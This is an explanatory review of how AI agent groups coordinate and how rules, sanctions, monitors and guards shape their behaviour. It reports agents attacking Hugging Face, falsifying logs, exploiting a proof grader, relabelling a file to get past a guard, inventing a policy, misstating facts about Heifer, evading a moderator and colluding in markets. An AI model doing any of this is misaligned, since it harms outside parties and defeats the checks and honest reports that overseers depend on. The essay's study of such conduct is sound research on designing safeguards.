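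The agent that started the board was looking for help with its own task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. Another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget then arrived, and the founder handed over its notes. The newcomer became the most important early coordinator. It sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, though its share fell over time as other coordinators emerged.

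It also delegated indirectly, as agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but produce useful information for the rest.

The agents developed conventions as they needed them. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and "owner" for the agent responsible for a shared item. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It checked how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked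 the teammate. The rules worked less well when another agent gave everyone about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal and then went ahead.

Agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes twice, but nobody used the first one. A few hours later, a different agent created its own and told others how to leave messages there, and other agents copied the idea. Agents began signing messages after one accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unintended action. At least 19 agents then published keys that let others check who had written a message. However, they signed only 429 messages, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

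METR didn't notice free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some sacrificed their own chances for the group. This doesn't refute Olson, because many of the agents expected to fail and so had little to lose. About 95% of the agents involved also ran the same internal research model, and one researcher said agents had received some training in working together. Agents with achievable tasks and rival owners might behave differently.

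On 11 July most of the agents on the board began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for several hours. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

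Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when a situation prompts bad behaviour in a model, many copies may show it at once, which fits this case.

At least one agent refused to join. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered doing so. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

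The investigation had important limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine, supplied the records and could remove confidential details from the report. The records covered most of the activity, and agents had falsified small parts of some of them. There was far too much to read, so the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they worry that it described the agents too charitably or made them seem better coordinated than they were.

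The number of messages and the use of labels such as VETO are therefore more certain than the agents' motives. It is also unclear how much this organisation helped. An agent working alone could not have run some of the experiments, but the agents never found the general method of cheating they wanted during the period METR studied.

### How much were people steering?

OpenAI hadn't asked its agents to form an organisation. In AI Village, people set most of the goals, which each last one to three weeks, and the agents occasionally choose their own. In the first season, the four agents also shared their chat room with human visitors (Tekofsky, *Season 1 Recap*).

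The agents in the Village elected a leader to choose that week's goal, but only because the organisers told them to. According to a summary by AI Digest, which runs the project, the agents planned an online ballot but never published it. They voted in the chat instead, and three candidates tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff by seven votes to one and chose to build an interactive story. When it was unclear whether to hold another election the next day, GPT-5.1 ruled that the leader's term lasted a week. An AI model wrote AI Digest's summary, so some details may be wrong.

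The agents improvised the procedure, but improvised procedures are easy to abuse. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village* mentions another vote, for an operations lead, in which OpenAI's model o3 broke a tie in its own favour by citing a policy that didn't exist. The model may have made up the policy deliberately or been mistaken.

Human influence was harder to see on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, which drew worldwide coverage. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. Most of the agents run on software that activates them at regular intervals, and a person who tells an agent to post disrupts that pattern.

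Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous. Another 54.8% posted so irregularly that people were probably prompting them, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent. The platform claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them.

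Timing is indirect evidence of human influence, since a technical fault can also make an agent post irregularly. After a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to reconnect their agents by hand, the irregular agents came back first, which supports the method. But other possible signs of human influence, such as promotional language, were no more common among irregular agents. The percentages are therefore rough. The viral stories are also doubtful because investigators found that several of the most popular screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

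*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments on Moltbook. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Voting was supposed to bring good material to the top, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes and only 1,084 received a downvote. Posts that exposed passwords and other credentials stayed up because the agents did almost nothing to moderate the site.

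Much of this behaviour came from a checklist that the agents regularly downloaded from the platform and followed. When the platform limited how often they could post, their behaviour changed immediately. They ignored the platform's advice to upvote good posts until upvoting became a step in the checklist. So the platform's owners had in effect designed many of the rules, even if they hadn't meant to design a society.

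*MoltNet* (2026) gives a more favourable account. It followed 148,000 Moltbook agents and found that they picked up each community's habits and objected when others broke them. Both accounts could be right, because an agent can copy a community's style without keeping to its subject. But such objections were probably rare, since Zerhoudi and colleagues classified only 0.01% of the relations they examined as conflicts.

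### Checks that did not take hold

Agents divided their work and invented conventions without being asked, and on the OpenAI board they also acquired leaders. They were much worse at creating checks on each other, although some tried.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and forbade them to cheat. The agents had honestly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader that let false proofs pass. The system put every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the false ones and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false proofs of the other 34 conjectures.

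Nine of the agents cheated readily, and five more did so after first refusing. Another 62 never noticed. The remaining 24 protested by warning others and reporting the flaw, and one announced a boycott. But they had no way to remove a false proof or penalise a cheat, and their complaints went to a channel nobody was reading. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the same behaviour appeared in repeated runs.

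The five agents that changed their minds resemble the farmers in Ostrom's account, who would follow the rules as long as most others did. Each problem closed as soon as an agent submitted an accepted proof, so honest agents saw fewer and fewer problems left to solve while the cheats went unpunished.

Agents often checked each other's work when they could test it. In AI Village, they put the interactive story through four rounds of repairs because one agent kept finding faults that another had missed. But none of these groups created a reviewer with the power to stop the others and enough independence to use that power.

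The agents also did not create a reliable way to appeal. During the sabotage game, the Village voted out Claude Code after a technical failure made it look guilty. An organiser confirmed the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let their vote stand. One agent recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed technical problems.

More written rules might not have helped. Kozobarich reports that the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution for making policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy. The Village agents also wrote guides and histories that later agents rarely read.

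People outside the group had the least protection. The charity Heifer International politely rejected a poverty-reduction tool that Village agents were promoting. The agents later told other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Fortune (2026) reported that other OpenAI agents made over 15,000 edits to a little-used German wiki, which they had turned into a message board. When these agents saw a human moderator deleting their pages, they began making backup copies, according to a timeline by the programmer Willison.

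There was one exception on the OpenAI board. An agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as a form of manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. But an agent with the same name as the objector had earlier posted working Hugging Face credentials for the others to use.

An agent benefits quickly from a shared convention or a division of labour, while a check takes effort and often protects somebody else. Agents on the OpenAI board made sacrifices for each other, so selfishness can't be the whole explanation. But their concern rarely extended beyond the board. Hugging Face had no say there and had to protect itself by cutting off the agents' access.

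## Which rules and sanctions have changed the behaviour of AI agents?

In Google DeepMind's experiment, 24 agents protested against cheating but could not penalise it. Other researchers have given agents the power to impose penalties, or set rules for them from outside, and measured the effects.

### Keeping a fishery alive

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a commons simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents running the same model share a resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, and repeatedly decide how much to take. Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. The agents can each take 10 tonnes every month indefinitely. If each takes 15 from a full lake, it will hold only 50 tonnes the next month, and the same catch would then empty it.

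Even the best model of 2024 kept the shared resource going in fewer than 54% of its runs. Communication between the agents was key to success. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes one remedy, which was to tell each agent how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink.

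In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to the fishery. Candidates proposed plans for managing it, and the other agents voted. The winner couldn't punish anyone, but it was the only agent that could see what each of the others had caught, and it reported on this to the group. Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more fish in total and lasted 129% longer than groups without leaders.

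Elections seem to have helped mainly by removing bad leaders. Among GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest, groups with elected leaders lasted an average of 4.5 of the six rounds, compared with 5.8 for groups with a permanent leader who cared about everyone and 1.1 for groups with a permanent, highly competitive leader. The comparison with leaderless groups is less clear, because four of the eight members in an elected group were candidates with assigned personalities. Part of the benefit may have come from members instructed to care about the group.

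### Agents that write their own laws

Agents in that experiment did not have to follow a leader's plan. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let five agents write binding laws as short computer programs. The simulation tested each law on a copy of the game and showed the voters its effects. Laws that won a majority stayed in force. They could cap catches, impose fines, move fish between members' accounts or expel a member.

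Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. A group succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled some members. Rehm ran 40 games in each setting, five with each of eight models.

When there were enough fish for everyone, groups with laws succeeded in 75% of games (30), compared with 52.5% (21) for groups without them. The difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons Rehm made.

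When fish were scarce, laws hardly helped. The lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units a round, while five agents needed 35. No group without laws succeeded, and only one of the 40 with laws did. Four agents would have needed exactly 28 units, so expelling one member early enough could have balanced supply and demand. The agents often proposed expulsions but almost always voted them down. Of the 118 proposals that named whom to expel, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, which gave the agents some reason to reject them.

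Rehm tried three remedies in the game with scarce fish. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised the success rate to 15%, but the improvement wasn't statistically reliable. Giving agents more time to reason raised it to 27.5%, but every successful group succeeded by expelling members. A shared reserve of 100 units also raised it to 27.5%, and 10 of those 11 successful groups kept all five members. The reserve could cover a shortfall of seven units per round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. This made sacrifice unnecessary, although the agents still had to pass a law to share the reserve.

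To find out why expulsions failed, Rehm varied only when a law would expel an agent and whether the ballot named that agent. About 8% of voters approved the immediate expulsion of a named agent, while about 55% approved the delayed expulsion of an unnamed one. Buchanan and Tullock's theory of constitutions might lead us to expect this, since it concerns people who don't yet know how a rule will affect them. But delay mattered more than anonymity, as 33% approved the delayed expulsion of a named agent and only 15% approved the immediate expulsion of an unnamed one.

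Small changes in wording also had large effects. When fish were scarce, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after reading a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a note about self-interest. Support for expelling another agent fell by 28 points when the agents learned that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning, none of which existed in this case. It fell by only 10 points when they learned that the expelled agent would not survive. We can therefore infer little from these votes about what the agents would accept if the same law were described differently.

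### Rewards, punishments and contracts

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to join a group with sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and chose between two groups. Each group had a common pot that multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. The agents couldn't talk, and the researchers shuffled their names every round.

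Agents running Llama 3.3 chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. People contributed 18.3 on average in the 2006 experiment that this one imitates. But they gave about five punishments for every three rewards, while every AI model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished anyone.

Each punishment reduces the group's total by four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one member to another. GPT-4o's groups earned the most, 48 tokens a round out of a possible 52, though they contributed less than Llama's. In one run, agents using o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting punished almost as often as they rewarded, and earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Ostrom's laboratory groups lost their gains in a similar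 way when they could fine each other but not talk.

Models trained to reason at length cooperated less in this study. Agents running o1-mini contributed 5 tokens on average and often explained that free-riding earned the most. More recent results suggest that long reasoning is not the main cause. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which each player gains by being selfish. Without an institution, the newer models were almost always selfish, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

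Tewolde and colleagues then added different institutions. On their scale, 0% is the payoff when everyone is selfish and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Institution | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation, with a longer chain of records | Partners change, and agents also see how a partner's earlier partners had behaved | 23% |
| Reputation, with a simple record | Partners change, and agents see only a partner's own recent games | 32% |
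| Repetition | The same agents keep playing each other | 59% |
| Mediator | Agents can let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

One of these games shows why contracts work. Two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both are selfish. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. A player therefore earns one point more by being selfish, whatever the other does. If they sign a contract that requires a selfish player to give the other 2 points, being selfish always earns 1 point (3 − 2 if the other cooperates, 1 − 2 + 2 if both are selfish), while cooperating always earns 2.

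Tewolde and colleagues proved that most of these institutions, including the longer record, could in principle support full cooperation. In practice, reputation worked badly, and more information made it worse. When partners changed, agents cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Greif's Maghribi traders could rely on reputation because an honest agent expected more work, whereas these AI agents gave each other little reason to expect that cooperating would be rewarded.

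The program collected every payment under the contracts automatically and at no cost, an advantage that few real contracts have. When agents work for different owners, somebody has to find out who broke the contract and make them pay.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

A simple example shows what such enforcement has to achieve. Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces, each makes 30 units, the price is 40, and each earns 30 × (40 − 10) = 900. If they collude to maximise joint profit, each makes 22.5 units, the price rises to 55, and each earns 22.5 × (55 − 10) = 1,012.5.

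Collusion therefore brings each firm an extra 112.5 a round. To deter it, the expected penalty per round (the chance of detection multiplied by the fine) must exceed 112.5. If the chance of detection is one in four, the fine must exceed 450.

The fine must be larger if the monitor sometimes fines honest firms by mistake. If an honest firm has a 10% chance of being fined, colluding raises that chance by only 15 percentage points, to 25%, so the fine has to exceed 112.5/0.15, or 750.

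*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in a similar but more complicated market. Two AI agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products, and each decided how much of each to make. They couldn't send messages, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes on what they had learned. Firms in this market can collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to their rival. The researchers measured how far the firms specialised, and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what competing firms would do.

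They ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements:

- With no rules, the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- With a written prohibition, their instructions also forbade collusion, dividing up products and restricting output. The text warned that someone might be monitoring them but set no penalties.
- With enforcement, a public rule graph set out the statuses a firm could have (in good standing, warned, fined or suspended) and what would move it from one to another. One program looked for signs of collusion in the market's results, and another applied the penalties. Firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing.

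| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion, and agents running GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without any rules. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

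The threat of penalties alone was rarely enough. The programs took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first fine was 35% of a firm's profit for the round, and later fines rose to 75% and then 100%, much like Ostrom's graduated sanctions. In the simple market above, 35% of a colluding firm's profit is about 354. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected penalty would be 89, too little to deter collusion. A 75% fine would raise the expected penalty to 190, so an escalating schedule may deter collusion only after firms have been fined.

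There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, the monitor and the researchers' final score relied on largely the same measures, so firms could improve their score by satisfying the monitor. For example, both firms could sell both products while still keeping output low and prices high. Second, lower profits suggest that competition did increase, but the fines caused some of that fall.

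The enforced arrangement also gave agents better information. Each round, they received a notice with their current status and advice on how to improve it, including "Diversify across commodities". The researchers could have separated the effect of the advice from that of the fines by sending some firms the same notices without fining them.

### When a written rule was enough

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, argue that capable agents may treat written rules as non-binding when the rules get in the way of their goals. The market experiment fits this view, but a study from August 2026 complicates it.

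*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) presents the first results from POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents. The study covered 5,280 episodes, including 2,304 in the main experiment. In that experiment, an agent working for one organisation has a confidential file and needs a specialist to complete a task. The agent earns 10 points for sending the file to a specialist at another organisation without approval, which the rules forbid, and 9 points for sending it with approval. Using a specialist inside its own organisation earns 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the scenario.

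In some scenarios, an agent that relabelled or reformatted the file could be misled, because a label might then show that sharing was allowed although the original restriction still applied.

The experiment compared six arrangements, with 384 episodes each. In two of them, a guard program checked each action and could block it. After a block, the agent could try something else.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
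|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that trusts the changeable label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original restriction and any later approval | 0 | 367 |

All 22 violations under the weaker guard happened in scenarios with the trap. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them, Mistral Small 4 for four, and the other two models for none. In one violation, an agent running DeepSeek noticed that the guard would block the transfer, relabelled the file and then sent it. The researchers built this weakness themselves, so the experiment can't show how common such weaknesses are, but nobody told the agents to look for it.

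The detailed rule and the better guard both led to zero violations. Agents that had read the detailed rule never tried to break it. Under the better guard, agents tried to send the file improperly in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them each time. They then finished the task properly in 44 of those episodes. A fault in the guard would therefore have let violations through immediately, while the written rule depended on the agents continuing to follow it. Even with no violations in 384 episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

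These results don't show that text works better than code, because the agents given the detailed rule were told that relabelling a file does not lift its restriction, while the agents under the weaker guard were not. The main experiment also provides little evidence about groups, because only one agent made decisions in each episode.

In a smaller experiment, POLIS did use groups. Four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and no agent could receive credit for a request above 30. Some agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 once they knew the limit. Among agents instructed to maximise the group's welfare, this happened in 16 of 256 decisions, compared with 2 when the limit was hidden. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number to zero.

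With no limit on requests, GPT-4.1 Mini agents divided the computing power less efficiently when their goal was the group's total welfare than when each agent looked after its own task. Some agents had requested enough for the whole group, and when four did this at once, it distorted the shares. This was noticed only after the main analysis, so it needs a separate test.

### Why the written rule failed in the market

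The rule about the confidential file forbade a single action that an agent could recognise before taking it. Dividing a market is harder to recognise because it can develop over many rounds, as each firm produces more of whatever has been profitable, without any one decision looking like an agreement.

The market prohibition also gave instructions that could conflict. It forbade firms to specialise in a way that left a product to their competitor, but instructed them to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit, so an agent could break the first instruction by following the second. The agent with the file had an easier choice, because it could ask for approval and lose only one point.

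Experience may also have mattered. The firms saw their profits every round and could learn that collusion was profitable and went unpunished. An episode with the file ended after at most six actions, which left little time to learn that a rule was not enforced.

The POLIS results give some support to the first explanation, since a short rule prevented fewer violations than one that specified what counted as a violation. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving the firms a precise rule, such as a minimum quantity of each product per round. They could test the last by repeating the file task many times without punishing violations.

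For now, it seems reasonable to put clear prohibitions in writing and also block forbidden actions where a program can identify them. When individually acceptable actions form a harmful pattern, someone has to watch the results and attach consequences to them.

### What has worked against cartels

Governments have dealt with the same difficulty in cartels, which are groups of firms that collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the measures governments use and suggests versions for AI agents. Only some of these have been tested in experiments.

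| Measure | Example among firms | Version for AI agents | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Fines, loss of tools, exclusion from a market | Fines tested in simulated markets |
| Leniency | MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by exposing the truck cartel | The first agent to report collusion avoids the penalty | Proposed only |
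| Whistleblowing | American financial regulators pay for useful tips | Agents earn rewards for reports that prove correct | Proposed only |
| Monitoring and audit | Regulators screen bids and prices in electricity markets | Programs watch for suspicious patterns, with some random audits | Monitoring tested together with fines; random audits proposed |
| Market design | Shipping companies had to stop announcing future price rises | Limits on what agents can see and say, or a mixture of models | Tested in part, with mixed results |
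| Independent oversight | Outside monitors attend meetings about construction contracts | Different teams run the agents and check them | Proposed only |

A simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), described by Idowu and colleagues, adds to the evidence for fines from the market experiment above. In the simulation, simpler learning programs set prices and were penalised for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty increased. These programs learned by trial and error and were not language models, so the result supports the general idea of deterrence more than any particular fine for AI agents.

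Research has produced conflicting results on whether mixing different models reduces collusion. Keppo and colleagues (2025), cited by Idowu and colleagues, found that more agents and more varied models reduced it. But in the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. That experiment had only two firms in each market, and variety may matter more when several firms have to coordinate. Restricting communication isn't sufficient to prevent collusion either, since the sellers in Anthropic's tests matched prices without private messages.

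Leniency is attractive because it makes colluding agents distrust each other. Suppose the two firms in the simple market each face a fine of 500, and the first to report the other pays nothing. Keeping quiet no longer guarantees that a firm avoids the fine, because the other might report first. Banerjee (2023) proposes applying this idea to programs that set prices. An authority promises to compensate the first seller to cut its price for income lost if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. If the sellers believe the promise, they should all compete and the authority should never have to pay.

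Nobody has shown that rewarding AI agents for reporting collusion works, and there are reasons to doubt it. An agent could file a false report to harm a competitor, and checking many such reports could take a lot of resources. Two agents could also take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Agents that reach high prices without any agreement may have nothing to confess, in which case only monitoring the market would reveal the problem.

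Measures against collusion can also damage useful cooperation. GovSim's agents, for example, relied on communication to preserve their fishery. A platform could let agents talk freely when they share a resource and restrict their communication when they are supposed to compete.

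## Where do AI agents differ from people in ways that matter for institutions?

Human institutions rely on many features of their members that AI agents may lack, including lasting names, fear of loss and separately formed opinions. Designers may need to find substitutes for these features. In the market experiment, for example, fines changed what the agents did although no agent owned any money. Each fine lowered the profit the agents had been instructed to maximise, whereas a human merchant would care about a fine without any instructions.

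### Reputation and lasting identity

An AI agent can take a new name in seconds, whereas a Maghribi trader who had embezzled a partner's money couldn't easily take on a new identity. An agent's owner can also copy it, wipe its memory or replace the model behind it.

In the earlier trading example, honest trade earned 3 units a round and the discount factor was 0.9. Cheating brought an extra 2 units, but a full boycott lost the cheater 27 units of future earnings. A cheater who can return in the next round under a new name pays only the price of the name, so cheating is profitable whenever that price is below 2 units.

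*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that can abandon a damaged reputation and start again. In the model, an agent with better ratings and a longer record gets more business. But more business also gives it more to steal, so a good reputation increases the temptation to cheat as well as the reward for honesty.

One remedy is a trial period. Suppose newcomers must spend three rounds on small jobs that earn 2 units each and offer nothing to steal. A cheat who starts again then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 units, more than the 2 units gained by cheating, but honest newcomers must go through the same trial. Another remedy is a deposit of, say, 3 units, which a cheat forfeits, though somebody has to decide who cheated. An honest agent that values a unit next round at 0.9 units now loses 0.3 units a round, a tenth of its income, while its deposit is locked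 away. Gatta and colleagues add that this cost can affect how hard an honest agent works.

New identities and ratings are cheap under ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain together). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed the standard on three blockchains from January to May 2026, when it attracted more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings. Owners couldn't rate their own agents directly, but they could do it from other accounts. At the typical cost per rating, a thousand fake ones would have cost about $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base.

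Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fakes. Without their ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum and 87% of those on Base had no valid rating. Some flagged reviewers may have been genuine, but even if many were, the ratings would be a poor guide. An owner can also transfer an agent's registration, so a buyer may hold a good record without having done anything to earn it.

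### Having something to lose

The Tokugawa shoguns held the lords' families hostage, and Athens could take an official's property. An AI agent has no family and usually no property. A designer can lower its score, take away its tools or shut it down, but these are penalties only if they interfere with something the agent is trying to achieve. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, so threatening to fail them would not have deterred them.

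Shutdown is an unreliable threat too. In Rehm's fishery, agents' willingness to accept their own removal depended heavily on the note they had read. It is also unclear what an agent would count as its own removal. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* describes research by Douglas and colleagues, who found that a model may identify with its weights (the numbers set in training), one running copy, a persona or a whole family of models. A conversation with a user can change which of these it identifies with. An agent that identifies with a group of copies may not mind losing one of them.

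Operators can also change a population without deterring any agents, by deleting some and copying others. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) argues that human and AI members of a firm may face different selection pressures for reasons like this. Operators will probably copy the agents that earn the most, so if cheating is profitable and undetected, the share of cheats will grow even if no individual agent becomes less honest.

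### Votes and reviews

Anthropic's experiments showed that copies of one model tend to agree with each other, whereas jurors bring different experiences to a case. Agents are also hard to count. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that hundreds of copies can use one credential at once and inflate a vote.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that biometric checks, which can show that an account belongs to a unique person, don't work for agents. It suggests counting agents by model fingerprints, operators' statements or deposits. Counting by model, however, could give two rival companies one vote between them if they use the same model. If operators vouch for their own agents, one person with five companies may get five votes, and deposits favour the rich.

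A reviewer must also look at the evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different principals and kept their files private. It found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. It had only read text that another agent had quoted. The analysis was partly automated and may have missed a few checks, but they must at least be rare.

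The obvious substitute is to make checking compulsory. In the same study, agents' claims did get checked when a program compared the results and reported a failure. But a program can recalculate a total more easily than it can judge whether a business plan is sensible.

### Reciprocity without effort

Writing a scientific paper used to take months, which limited how many papers each author asked others to review. Törnberg points out that AI agents can produce scientific claims in bulk without a matching increase in careful review. His review credits are meant to correct this, but an agent can write a worthless review as easily as a worthless paper, so the scarce resource is now the ability to tell whether a review is any good.

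The ratings on ERC-8004 have the same problem. According to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98% of them came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a job. Requiring proof of payment would help less than it seems, because an operator who buys from its own agent gets the money back and loses only the transaction fee. The operator would not get back a fee paid to the registry, but honest customers would have to pay that fee too.

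### Consent and the right to leave

Valencia's farmers had crops to protect, so their consent to a rule was some evidence that it served them. There is also some evidence that AI models have preferences of their own, but consistent choices don't show that a model has interests a rule could harm. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study in which larger models chose more consistently between pairs of outcomes. They also cite tests of about forty models on moral dilemmas, in which at least one model from each major developer chose as if it had a fairly stable set of moral preferences. The choices of Rehm's agents, however, changed with the wording.

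For now, the better substitute is the consent of the principals, who can decide whether to enter their agents in a market and when to withdraw them. This leaves out anyone who has no agent there, such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to anything on the OpenAI message board.

In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Séb Krier, a specialist in AI governance, argues that designers have an advantage because agents can't leave for a competing system with weaker penalties. But when people left, rulers could learn that their rules were bad, and designers of agent systems don't get that warning. Confinement can also fail. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents with unachievable goals sometimes looked for ways around their restrictions.

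### Making the operator responsible

Most of these substitutes depend on knowing who is behind an agent. A persistent identifier is supposed to show this, but it may refer to an account, a running copy, a model or an operator, and any of these can change while the others stay the same. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists two ways to exploit this: secretly swapping the model behind an identity and refusing to acknowledge one's own agent.

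A valid credential doesn't show that an agent is still following its principal's instructions, since an attacker may have redirected it. *AI Identity* suggests that each agent sign a record of who gave it the work and whom it passed the work to, so that investigators could trace the chain of delegation. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds that researchers have not yet fully solved the problem of verifiably linking user, code and responsibility.

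Törnberg proposes holding identifiable people or organisations accountable for the agents they operate, with records of what the agents did and which models they used. This is the most promising response to the problems of reputation and sanctions, because an operator has a name that is hard to change and usually has something to lose. Courts can already apply this approach in simple cases. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

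Liability works less well when the operator couldn't pay for the harm in full. Suppose an agent might cause 1,000 units of harm, and a precaution costing 20 units would reduce the chance from 5% to 1%. For an operator able to pay in full, the precaution reduces expected liability by 40 units, which is more than it costs. For an operator with only 300 units, the reduction is 12, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. An operator would need more than 500 units at stake for the precaution to be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance or a deposit could provide that, but would keep some small operators out.

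Harm that involves several operators is harder still. Reid and colleagues warn that an error can spread from one organisation's agent to another's when neither organisation can see the whole path. The operator was at least clear in the attack on Hugging Face, because all the agents were running at OpenAI. If the roughly 700 agents had belonged to 700 different customers, each customer's share of the damage might have been too small to sue over. It would also seem unfair to blame only the customers if a flaw in the developer's model had made their agents join in.

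### What designers can do with agents

Designers of agent systems can record every message, which no emperor or city could do. Nobody knows everything the Tang chief ministers said to each other before an edict reached the Chancellery, for example. Krier compares such a system to a company that has to do all its business in writing. But METR's investigators had far more records than they could read, and agents had falsified some of them. A company's logs also stop where another company's agent takes over.

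Designers can adjust agents' incentives quickly. Krier points out that adding a checker or auditing more often takes much less time than retraining a model. This also lets designers make quick corrections when agents learn to satisfy the checker without doing what the designers wanted.

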